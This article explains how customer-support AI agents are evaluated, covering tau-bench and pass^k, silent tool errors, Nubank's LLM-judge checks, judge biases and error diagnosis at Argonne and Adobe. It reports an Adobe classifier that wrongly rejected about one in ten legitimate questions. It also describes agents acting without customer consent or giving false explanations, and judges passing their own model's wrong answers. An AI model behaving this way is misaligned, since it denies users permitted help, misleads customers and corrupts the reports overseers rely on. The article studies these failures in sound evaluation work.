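That check would miss a mistake from an actual test on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) describes a customer who asked to change a pair of earbuds to a blue pair at the same price or less. The agent offered one blue pair for $226.49, the customer agreed, and the agent wrote "Confirmed" and listed the change and the $30.18 refund. All of this matched the database. But several other blue pairs also qualified, and the customer would have preferred one of them. The database comparison caught the error because the required state contained a different item.

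An agent can also make a correct change too early. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from one order, but the policy allowed only one exchange per order. GPT-4o exchanged the keyboard and reported the details correctly. After that exchange, the thermostat could no longer be exchanged.

### Success on every attempt

An agent may handle a request correctly once and fail the next time. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate is

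$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes. The usual measure for code, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

Suppose two agents each try two tasks four times:

| | Successes on task 1 | Successes on task 2 | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass@2 |
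|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent Y | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Only one of the six possible pairs from four trials contains both of agent Y's successes on a task, so its pass^2 is 1/6. Agent Y would be the better choice for writing code if a program can test several attempts and keep one that works, but in customer support, the first attempt may already have cancelled an order.

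In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If every task had been equally difficult, pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61⁸), so the agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. The average success rate, pass^1, is still the better estimate of how many customers get the right result. But when pass^k is low, one successful test of a request is weak evidence that the agent will handle the same request correctly for the next customer.

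### Scores since 2024

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom test in which the simulated customer also has tools. In one task, John Smith's phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can't fix either problem itself, so it has to guide him through the steps. At the end, a program checks whether the phone is connected. The agent fails if the phone still has no service, even if its instructions were accurate, so the test directly measures a kind of unhelpful resolution.

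This was difficult for the models of the time. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, and its success rate was 18 percentage points higher when it could operate the phone itself. The table compares GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o and Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha. Kolibri-1's October 2026 results appear on LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page.

| Model | Year of result | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
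|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 61% | 35% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 74% | 56% | 34% |
| Kolibri-1 | 2026 | 69.9% | 76.7% | 94.7% |

The simulated customers and versions of the tasks differ, so small gaps between scores mean little, but the rise in telecom is too large for these differences to explain. Codesota's *tau2 bench* page lists averages across domains of 89.7% for GLM-5 and 86.7% for Qwen3.5-397B, two open-weight models from 2026. Stronger closed models have since appeared, so these figures don't show the most that agents can do. A newer banking test is much harder, and Kolibri-1 solved only 38.1% of it.

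Some recent models are still inconsistent. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on the English tasks, using corrected versions of the retail and airline tasks. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded in 75% of attempts, GPT-5-mini in 66% and Qwen3-235B in 45%. On average, the agents were about two-thirds as likely to succeed three times in a row as to succeed in a single attempt.

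### Tools that return the wrong value

The tools in τ-bench always return what the database contains. In a company, a software update or a change in the data can make a tool return a value that looks normal but is wrong. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Tencent, calls this a silent error and tests whether agents recover from it.

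The experiment used recorded runs of nine e-commerce processes, such as product recommendation, and focused on 167 points at which a value returned by a tool affected the result. Each point had three versions of the run so far: one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value, and one with an obvious failure such as an error message. The agent then continued freely. It could always recover by calling the original tool again to get the correct value.

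The table shows the range of success rates across ten models.

| Value the agent received | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Correct | 72–83% |
| Obvious failure | 51–56% |
| Plausible but wrong | 28–40% |

The models detected a silent error and tried to address it in only 21–34% of cases. When a model detected the error and called the original tool again, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% when it detected the error but didn't call the tool again.

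One type of silent error replaced an item with a similar but incorrect one, so the agent received a wrong identifier rather than inventing it. Agents noticed 26% of these errors and completed 51% of the tasks, a better result than for any other type. They did worst, with 14% success, when the error made a category too broad or too narrow. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that an agent can check a wrong ID against the tool's response, while a wrong category looks odd only in context. The comparison uses only 23 points for similar items and 17 for categories.

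The researchers also told three models to consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. The models noticed more errors and repeated more tool calls, but their success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not rise at all.

These results are indirect evidence about agents that change records, because the tasks ended with an answer or recommendation that an LLM judge assessed for correctness. In a real company, a faulty tool may also return the same wrong value when the agent calls it again, which would make recovery harder. Claim-level checks would not help because they assume the tool's result is correct. To find a silent error, the operator needs to check the tool's result against a second source, such as the order number in the customer's confirmation email.

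### Faulty tasks and simulated customers

Like any reference answer, a required final state can be wrong. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. An agent that follows the policy correctly can fail such a task. Princeton HAL also offers a version with the remaining 26 tasks, and later releases of the benchmark have corrected many of the faults. The 35% for GPT-4o in the table above comes from the original tasks, so part of the later rise in airline scores may be due to the corrections.

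The simulated customer can also cause a failure. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. A critical error is one that prevents the agent from completing the task.

| Domain | Conversations with a customer error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

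At these rates, an otherwise perfect agent could score at most 88% in retail. The telecom customer made fewer errors, which the researchers attribute to the phone's tools limiting what the customer can do and report. This may be one reason recent telecom scores are higher than retail scores.

Kantharuban and Mueller describe a retail conversation in which the agent had correctly updated an address and asked for permission to change a speaker. The simulated customer wrote "yes" and added the marker that ends the conversation. The conversation ended before the agent could make the change, so the final database was wrong.

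One study measured how much simulated customers affect the results by comparing them with people. GPT-5.2, acting as the agent, succeeded in 61% of 483 conversations in which people played the customer in retail and airline tasks. When language models played the customer with the benchmark's standard instructions, the same agent succeeded in 70% of conversations with GPT-5.4 Mini and in 40% with either Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. A 30-point difference between two published scores could therefore come entirely from the choice of simulated customer.

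In the study, a language model labelled the causes of failures. It attributed 21% of the failures in conversations with people to the user, compared with 9–35% in conversations with the three standard simulators. With USP, a model trained specifically to imitate users, the share was 94%, and the agent succeeded in only 7% of conversations. A researcher had reviewed 300 of the labels while developing the categories and corrected one of the last hundred.

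A simulator that sounds more like a person is not necessarily better for testing. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a method called PPol received the highest score from a classifier trained to recognise human behaviour. Yet the agent's success rate was 27% with PPol, 40% with the standard simulator and 61% with people. PPol had been optimised on the features the classifier used, so its high score is partly circular. Kantharuban and Mueller recommend comparing simulators with people on success rates and kinds of failure as well as on style. Their own simulator came closer to the human success rate than the standard one with Gemini, but not with Llama.

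### Right records, wrong explanation

The final database also doesn't show most of what the agent told the customer. Suppose the agent cancels the correct order for James Li but tells him that the refund will take five to seven business days. This is false, since refunds to a gift card are immediate under the shop's policy. The agent would still pass, because the database is correct and the program searches the messages only for information that the task specifically requires.

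Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full reward does not guarantee a successful conversation. For example, an agent could return the right item without first asking for the customer's agreement, even though the policy requires it to ask.

Comparing databases misses the most when the right action is to change nothing. If the policy forbids a request, an agent that invents a reason for refusing leaves the database in the same state as one that explains the rule correctly. The comparison would also have missed the wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, because it changed no records.

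τ²-bench can add other checks to a task. One option is a statement about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", which an LLM judge marks as true or false. The telecom tasks don't use this option. An agent that wrongly blamed a network outage but still got John Smith to turn off airplane mode and reinsert his SIM card would receive full marks.

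## Nubank: checks built for one task and compared with customer satisfaction

Unlike τ-bench tasks, real questions about missing bank cards don't come with a required final state, so the digital bank Nubank wrote pass-or-fail checks for its card-delivery agent and compared the results with customers' ratings. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* describes the agent and the tests.

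The agent looks up the customer's profile and the shipment's tracking data, asks questions about the address, and can order a replacement card.

### What the five checks look for

| Check | The agent fails if it… | Labelled examples | Share with the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reissue failure | mishandles a replacement card | 888 | 49% |
| Customer input verification | doesn't collect enough of a new address | 90 | 22% |
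| Delivery data check | doesn't use the delivery records properly | 816 | 43% |
| Response conciseness | writes too much | 246 | 49% |
| Resolution completeness | leaves the request unfinished | 90 | 49% |

The paper prints the rubric only for input verification, so the other descriptions rest on the checks' names and the agent's task.

Three operations analysts who knew the bank's rules labelled each example and wrote down their reasons, and the majority label became the final one. The paper doesn't report how often the three agreed, so some of the judges' apparent errors may come from examples the analysts themselves found unclear.

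Under the input-verification rubric, an agent that sends a card to a new address must ask for the street and number, city, state and postal code, plus at least one extra detail such as an apartment number. If the customer confirms the address on file, that is enough. Suppose the reference reply is:

> i can send a new card please give me your street and number city state postcode and apartment number

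An agent that leaves out "and apartment number" gets a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.91, but it fails the check unless the customer volunteers an extra detail. Another agent asks "should the new card go to the address on file", the customer says yes, and the agent passes despite a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.14.

The other checks also depend on more than the wording of one reply. An agent can write "Your card should arrive on Thursday" after guessing instead of looking up the shipment, or "I have ordered a new card" when the order failed. A conversation can be incomplete even though every reply resembles its reference, for example if the agent explains that the card is lost but never offers a replacement. Of these qualities, similarity scores come closest to measuring conciseness, since extra words lower precision.

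### From 12 lines of instructions to 80

An LLM judge based on GPT-4.1-mini applies each check. With the first prompt for input verification, which had about 12 lines, the judge gave failing grades to some conversations in which the customer only wanted tracking information and others in which the customer had already confirmed the address on file.

The team improved the prompts with GEPA, an optimiser in DSPy, the tool that Dropbox also used for its judges. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, studied the judge's mistakes together with the analysts' written reasons and proposed new instructions. The resulting prompt for input verification has about 80 lines and takes the judge through four questions:

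1. Does the customer need a replacement card?
2. Does the bank have to deliver a physical card?
3. Has the customer confirmed the address on file?
4. If not, did the agent handle the new address correctly?

The agent passes immediately if the answer to either of the first two questions is no or the answer to the third is yes.

The team set aside 30% of the examples for a final test. The table shows how often the judge matched the analysts' majority label.

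| Check | Always guessing the commoner label | First prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reissue failure | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Customer input verification | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Delivery data check | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Response conciseness | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The table of results has no row for resolution completeness.

With its first prompt, the input-verification judge was less accurate than a program that gives every conversation the same label. Its final accuracy of 88.9% is much better, but the test set has only 27 examples (30% of 90). The optimised judge gets 24 of them right, and the same-label program gets 21. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy runs from about 72% to 96%, so its true advantage over the program could be zero. The paper's interval of ±0.00 reflects only repeated runs on the same examples.

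The delivery-data judge was still wrong on 27% of its test examples, which makes it a poor guide to any single conversation. Like BLEU, it is more useful for averages, so it could still help compare versions of the agent. Suppose it is right 73% of the time on both good and bad conversations, and a new version cuts the true failure rate from 30% to 20%. The judge's reported rate would fall from 40.8% to 36.2%, which correctly shows an improvement but less than half its real size.

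### Cohen's kappa

When one label is much more common than the other, a judge can reach high accuracy without recognising any failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of examples on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own proportions of passes and failures but assigned them at random.

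Suppose analysts and a judge label the same 100 conversations:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts pass | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Analysts fail | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The judge and the analysts agree on 72 + 17 = 89 conversations, so *p*ₒ is 0.89. By chance, both would pass 0.78 × 0.77 of the conversations and both would fail 0.22 × 0.23, so *p*ₑ is about 0.65. Kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.68. A judge that passed everything would agree with the analysts 78% of the time, but *p*ₑ would also be 0.78, so its kappa would be 0.

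The correction for chance agreement can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks. On RewardBench, where a judge chooses the better of two answers, the small model Qwen 3 8B matched the labels 83% of the time, but its kappa was 0.62. They recommend treating kappa or a similar measure as the main figure. Nubank's paper reports only accuracy for its judges against the analysts, and uses kappa to compare judge models with one another.

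### Why agreement between judges is not correctness

The team had seven models apply the reissue check. With the first prompt, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each had a kappa of 0.00. With the optimised prompt, GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.745, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o reached 0.895, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950.

According to the paper, the initial zero arose because GPT-4.1-mini gave every test example the same label. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy table, where the same model got 77.8% of the reissue examples right with the first prompt. The two labels are almost equally common, so a judge that used only one of them would be right about half the time. The two results probably come from different prompts or examples, so the size of the rise in agreement is uncertain.

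Even a real rise in agreement would show only that the models interpret the instructions in the same way. If a rubric omitted the rule about confirmed addresses, all seven models could fail the same correct conversation. Agreement and correctness also seem to differ in Nubank's figures. With two almost equally common labels, an accuracy of 82.0% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4.1-mini and the analysts, so the judge agreed more closely with GPT-4.1 than with the analysts whose decisions it was supposed to reproduce.

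Other studies have found the same pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and their errors were correlated. One cause may be that the judges make the same mistake about the subject. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself.

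Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much such shared errors matter. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula for *k* equally correlated measurements gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative:

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Nubank reports that its scores are stable across vendors, but all seven models its paper lists for this test are from OpenAI.

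### Position, length and a judge's own output

Early LLM judges often preferred whichever answer came first. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how many more verdicts changed when two answers swapped places than when the judge saw the same prompt again. The difference was at most 6 in 100 for five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two from 2024. Norman and colleagues still found position bias in some judges. On a scale from 0 (none) to 0.5 (always the same position), their judges ranged from 0.002 to 0.192. The most biased one, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost exactly the same verdicts when they repeated the test, so a consistent judge can still be biased.

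Bias towards long answers has also weakened. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five judges from 2026 penalised it, sometimes so much that they rejected the better answer. The newer judges still reacted to an emotional tone, which could matter for support agents told to be empathetic.

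These results come from comparisons of two answers, so they may not apply to Nubank's binary checks, which grade one conversation at a time. The order of answers can't influence such a check, but a judge could still favour text from its own model. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this with pass-or-fail criteria in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). In one experiment, judges decided whether programs would pass certain unit tests, so the correct verdicts were known. When programs failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own as those written by an unrelated model. For most other judges, the ratio was between 1 and 2. In another experiment, a majority vote of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

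A model that can't solve a problem will often fail to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it, and this explains part of judges' apparent preference for their own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing a judge's own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the preference that earlier methods had measured. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the preference disappeared when judges had no information about the source. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score even when the label was false.

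At Nubank, GPT-4.1-mini judged agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The GPT-5 agent had lower failure rates on every check except conciseness, even though any bias in the judge towards the model most similar to it should have helped the GPT-4.1 agent. The GPT-5 agent also did better on customer satisfaction.

### Results with customers

Nubank measures satisfaction with the transactional net promoter score (tNPS). After a conversation, customers rate how likely they are to recommend the service, and the score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. The score would rise by 37 points if 18.5% of respondents changed from detractors to promoters, so a 37-point gain does not mean that 37% more customers were satisfied.

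The self-service rate is the share of customers who complete their request without a human agent. The table shows the percentage-point change in this rate for each of Nubank's five agents in live tests. It also compares the AI agent's satisfaction score with that of expert human agents.

| Agent | Change in satisfaction (tNPS) | Satisfaction compared with human experts | Change in self-service rate |
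|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | −23.6 | +2.9 |
| Card management | +38.3 | −1.1 | +4.8 |
| Card delivery | +37 | −10 | +29 |
| Product explainer | +12.3 | −6.2 | −1.5 |
| Credit limit | +4.5 | −7.1 | +7.5 |

The paper attributes the product explainer's lower self-service rate to temporary failures of requests to the language model.

A company can raise an agent's satisfaction score by transferring difficult cases to people, as the paper points out. Transfers can't explain the card delivery result, because the agent transferred fewer customers and still received better ratings. They may affect the comparison with human experts, who probably receive more of the difficult cases and frustrated customers.

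The gains also can't be credited to the checks alone. The first version of the card-delivery agent could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could also look up a shipment and order a new card, so customers had good reason to prefer them. The checks helped the team find faults and choose versions, but no second team built the same agent without the checks for comparison.

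### Do failure rates predict satisfaction?

T-Tech's template-trained agent scored better offline but did worse live. Nubank claims that its own offline measure reliably predicts results with customers. A chart in its paper plots the change in average failure rate against the change in satisfaction for versions V0 to V10 of the card-delivery agent. Versions V8 and V10 had failure rates about 20 to 25 points lower than V0 and the largest gains in satisfaction. V6 barely improved on either measure.

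The paper calls this a "strong positive correlation" but gives no coefficient. With so few versions, any coefficient would be imprecise. For ten versions, a correlation of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.95. The versions are also not independent, because each built on earlier ones. New tools and clearer procedures would reduce failures and please customers, so even the number of tools might correlate with satisfaction across these versions.

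The team had also used the checks to exclude weak versions before they reached customers, much as Dropbox uses its release gates. This protects customers, but it leaves no evidence of whether they would have liked the rejected versions. In a Spotify paper, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) recommends occasional randomised experiments to test whether such a relationship between checks and customer satisfaction still holds.

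Schultzberg also shows that a judge's agreement with people does not prove that its scores predict how a change will affect users. A judge that is equally accurate for both versions makes the difference between them look smaller, but one that is less accurate for one version can reverse it. Suppose the old agent fails in 20% of conversations and the new one in 15%. If the judge catches 60% of the old agent's failures and 90% of the new one's, with no false alarms, it reports failure rates of 12% for the old agent and 13.5% for the new one, so the better agent appears worse. This could happen if the new agent's mistakes were easier to notice.

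Nubank's follow-up paper, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), used a simulator called Snowglobe to play customers for four versions of the card-delivery agent. The failure rates in simulated and real conversations had a correlation of 0.74, and they ranked five of the six pairs of versions in the same order. A random ranking would do at least this well one time in six. More importantly, the same checks produced both sets of failure rates, so the correlation measures how realistic the simulation is, not whether the checks predict customer satisfaction.

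The follow-up does give sample sizes for live tests. The newer card-management agent raised satisfaction by 36.7 points compared with the card-delivery agent, among about 2,000 respondents (95% confidence interval 32.8–40.6). When the team later replaced its language model with Qwen3.5-122B, the self-service rate rose by 8.8 points, but satisfaction did not change significantly.

In simulated conversations before that replacement, Qwen's average failure rate over four checks was 20.9%, compared with 17.2% for the existing model. Qwen did better at completing conversations but failed the check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. The team revised the prompt to reduce these failures before the live test. A rule rejecting any model with a worse average would have excluded Qwen, which turned out well, but the team could see what to fix from the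 results of each check.

### No comparison with BLEU or ROUGE

Nubank dismisses BLEU and ROUGE, citing Liu and colleagues' study of Twitter and Ubuntu replies. It reports neither score for its agents, so there is no evidence that the checks track satisfaction better than BLEU would have. BLEU might have risen too, since later versions improved in many ways. The stronger argument for the checks is that a failed check shows which step to repair, for example when an agent never asked for the apartment number.

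The follow-up contains a small test of embedding similarity, to compare simulated conversations with real ones. Alcobaça and colleagues tested Snowglobe and a simpler simulator made from a prompted language model. They averaged the vectors of whole conversations and measured the cosine distance between real and simulated ones. Snowglobe's conversations were closer to the real ones for two versions of the agent, equally close for one and further away for one. But the simpler simulator gave the highest failure rate to the version that actually had the lowest, while Snowglobe ranked that version correctly. Embedding similarity therefore gave little indication of which simulator would help a team choose a version. It was also a poor guide to whether simulated customers wrote like real ones. Snowglobe's customers wrote a median of 111 words, compared with 19 for real customers.

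### A retail pipeline with less evidence for its scores

*Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), by Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues at the home-improvement retailer Lowe's, describes a much larger system for evaluating retail chatbots. Its LLM judges process about 50,000 records a day and have evaluated more than two million. The paper argues that BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR miss qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness but, like Nubank's paper, doesn't compare those metrics with the LLM judges' scores.

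Four people labelled 12,980 records to test the system. Each record received only one label, so the team can't calculate kappa between the annotators. The main result is a macro F1 of 0.93, an average that gives every category equal weight. This measures how well the judge sorts messages by topic and product group, not how well it decides whether a reply is correct. The paper also reports that human reviewers found 89% of translations acceptable.

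The judge also scores replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness and other qualities, but the paper doesn't report how well these scores agree with people's, or compare them with customer satisfaction or solved problems. The system automatically repeats an evaluation if a score is missing or outside the allowed range, but these format checks don't catch a wrong score within that range. For example, they would accept a 5 for truthfulness when a chatbot says that a store has a drill in stock and it doesn't.

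## Argonne's computing support assistant: tracing a bad answer to its cause

T-Tech's checks came from complaints that assessors repeatedly made about real answers. Error analysis turns this approach into a procedure in which a team reads real conversations, notes what went wrong, and builds checks for the problems it finds.

### From notes to checks

The steps below come from *AI Evals*, a guide on hamel.dev by the consultant Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach an evaluation course together.

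1. Collect about 100 varied conversations, with a full record of the assistant's searches and tool calls.
2. Have someone who knows the subject read at least 30 of them and note the first thing that went wrong in each.
3. Group the notes into failure modes and count them.
4. Let a language model look for more examples in the remaining conversations, and accept or reject each suggestion. Stop when new conversations no longer add or change a failure mode.
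5. Fix the simple problems, then write a binary check for each important failure that persists.

The reader notes the first error in each conversation because it often causes the later ones. If an assistant looks up the wrong order, it will also get the price, delivery date and refund wrong, but only one fault needs repair. The reader goes through the first 30 conversations without a model's help because its suggestions could influence what the reader notices.

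*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes an apartment-leasing assistant made by Nurture Boss. Awkward conversation flow, failure to hand over to a person, and trouble with rescheduling accounted for over 60% of its problems. The assistant got dates wrong 66% of the time when users wrote things like "two weeks from now". After the team wrote tests for these errors and worked on them, its success rate with dates rose from 33% to 95%. Husain doesn't say how many conversations these percentages are based on, but the example shows how counting problems can help a team decide where to start.

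### Husain's case against ready-made metrics

In *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), Husain argues that similarity scores are not useful for judging the output of most AI applications. His example is an assistant for estate agents that suggests property showings at unavailable times. Detecting this error requires the calendar, which similarity scores don't use. A short program can check the suggested time against the calendar. An LLM judge can check whether the assistant confuses types of client, for instance by treating an investor as a first-time buyer.

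hamel.dev's *Should I use “ready-to-use” evaluation metrics?* (2025) extends the argument to ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Husain warns that these create false confidence, and says he has seen teams celebrate a 10% rise in a helpfulness score while users still struggled with basic tasks.

Husain sees only one use for such metrics in evaluation: finding conversations worth reading, much as low scores helped Dropbox catch its worst answers. The guide recommends including some random conversations in every batch to find failures the scores don't reflect. Husain also accepts similarity measures for search and for measuring how varied a system's outputs are.

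Husain sells consulting and training in this field, and he supports the argument with examples from his work, not a controlled comparison. The property example shows that similarity scores miss an important kind of error. The scores can still carry some information about quality, since they agreed fairly well with people's judgments in some tasks, such as the German legal problems.

### Five causes of a bad answer

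Husain and Shankar advise recording problems first and looking for causes later, once the team has decided which problems matter. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility in Illinois has automated much of the search for causes for its assistant, which answers questions about two supercomputers, Polaris and Aurora, using retrieval-augmented generation from user guides and other documentation. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate program diagnoses the assistant's answers afterwards.

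The program has 28 rules in a fixed order and applies the first one that fits. The table lists the possible causes roughly in that order.

| Cause | Evidence | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A tool call or service failed | Platform team |
| Prompt | The answer concerns the wrong system, or the assistant handled a clarifying question badly | Owners of the assistant's instructions |
| Missing documentation | The retrieved passages were insufficient, and a wider search found nothing better | Documentation team |
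| Failed retrieval | The documentation contains the information, but the assistant's search didn't return it | Search engineers |
| Model | The passages were sufficient, but the answer was still wrong or unsupported | Team that runs the model |

The evidence comes from two separate sets of tests. The first set grades the answer. One test checks each claim against the passages the assistant received, and another checks it against evidence retrieved separately for that claim. A claim that passes only the second test is probably true but still a grounding error. A third test looks for cited file paths, software modules and web pages that don't exist.

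The second set grades retrieval without using the answer. One check measures whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question. The other searches the whole collection with reworded queries to determine whether the information is there at all. Together, they show whether the documentation is missing or retrieval failed to find it.

The order of the rules matters because a failed search usually leads to a poor answer. If the program checked the answer first, it would attribute many search failures to the model. A similarity score could at best show that an answer was poor, not which of the five causes was responsible.

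### From a question to the documentation team

Some users asked about AI coding assistants, but the retrieved passages didn't contain enough information to answer their questions. A wider search found no coverage of five named tools. The program therefore attributed these failures to missing documentation, which the documentation team can fix. If the wider search had found a suitable page, the failures would have gone to the search engineers, and writing another page would have been wasted effort.

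The content owner approved a new page, and the researchers tested it by inserting it directly into the model's input. A measure of how many expected facts the answers used rose from 0.070 to 0.202. An unrelated page of the same size gave 0.060, so the improvement came from the page's content, not the added length.

The test covered only four questions, and the answers still lacked most of the expected facts. The test also bypassed the search, which might not find the page in practice. Neither the page nor any other documentation change from this process had reached the live assistant yet.

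Over a larger set of questions, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were already in the documentation. At most about a quarter were gaps in the documentation, so improving the search should help more than writing new pages. A team that knew only that its answers were incomplete could easily have written new pages instead.

### How often the diagnosis is right

Jiang and colleagues ran the program on 2,174 production turns, each a single reply from the assistant. It assigned a failure mode to 1,295 turns, marked 570 as healthy and left 309 (14.2%) unattributed. An earlier version left 900 (41.4%) unattributed, mostly because its test of the retrieved passages returned no result.

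Domain scientists labelled 150 turns to measure the program's accuracy. Its agreement with them rose from 108 to 123 turns as the researchers revised its rules and prompts. The researchers had used 98 of these turns to develop the changes. On the other 52, which came from separate sessions, agreement rose from 35 turns (67%) to 40 (77%).

A gain of five turns is weak evidence of improvement. Even if no diagnosis got worse, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time. Diagnoses also changed when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, 9 of 171 in one run and 11 in another. So they named in advance which cases a revision should improve and which it should leave alone. They accepted three revisions and rejected nine.

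The program still disagreed with the experts on almost a quarter of the separate turns, so 1,295 is not a reliable count of failures. The diagnoses are accurate enough to help sort a queue of work, but a person should confirm the cause before anyone makes a repair. The facility requires human approval for changes to the live system.

Counting failures also requires deciding how to treat repeated questions. One opening question appeared 33 times. Counting every turn shows how many users a fault affected, while counting each distinct question once better indicates how much there is to repair.

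The status of the facility's support tickets was unreliable, a problem similar to the one with T-Tech's closed conversations. Of the ticket threads marked complete, 18% had not been resolved, and 319 resolved threads had never been marked complete. A team that sampled only open tickets would have missed some of the unsolved problems.

### A repair with an adverse effect

In the most common prompt failure, the assistant asked a clarifying question although the retrieved passages already contained the answer. Jiang and colleagues changed the prompt and replayed 288 questions with two models. They also reran the old prompt because answers vary between runs.

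| Number of replies | Claude Opus 4.8, old prompt | New prompt | GPT-5.6, old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a clarifying question | 128 | 101 | 68 | 37 |
| Failed to ask when it should have | 4 | 9 | 17 | 24 |

The new prompt reduced clarifying questions, but it also made the assistant more likely to answer when it should have asked for clarification. A user who asked how to submit a job but didn't name a machine might receive instructions for Polaris when the job was meant for Aurora. A test that counted only clarifying questions would have shown a clear success.

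Beneficial changes outnumbered adverse ones by about four to one, but that isn't enough to decide whether the new prompt is better. An unnecessary question takes a moment of the user's time, while instructions for the wrong machine could do much more harm. The researchers left the decision to the facility's experts.

The second run of the old prompt also showed how much the results varied without a prompt change. Claude Opus 4.8 asked 145 clarifying questions in the first run, 44 more than with the new prompt. When the researchers reran the old prompt, it asked 17 fewer than in the first run, which reduced the difference to 27.

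### Adobe's ranking by severity

Adobe had met the problem of unequal errors in 2024 with an assistant for its business data platform. Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*, report that an early version had an error rate of over 50%, yet users didn't seem to think it was that bad. The team concluded that users tolerate some errors much better than others, and sorted them into three levels:

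| Level | What the user experiences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | The answer looks right but is wrong | A convincing invented explanation |
| Severity 1 | The answer looks wrong, and the user can't get a better one | A generic error message |
| Severity 2 | The answer looks wrong, but the user can recover | A misunderstood question that works after rephrasing |

Severity 0 is the worst because users may act on the wrong answer, and they lose trust in the assistant when they discover the error. Similarity scores would tend to reverse the severity ranking, because an error message shares almost no wording with the reference answer.

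User feedback was a poor substitute for reading conversations. Users gave no rating in 76% of interactions, and about 30% of the feedback came from one person. Users are also unlikely to report a Severity 0 error they haven't noticed.

One of Adobe's repairs also caused errors. The assistant was giving convincing but wrong answers to questions outside its subject, so the team added a classifier to reject those questions. About one in ten of its rejections was a mistake, which left users with legitimate questions without an answer, a Severity 1 error. The team couldn't improve the classifier quickly, so it let users override rejections.

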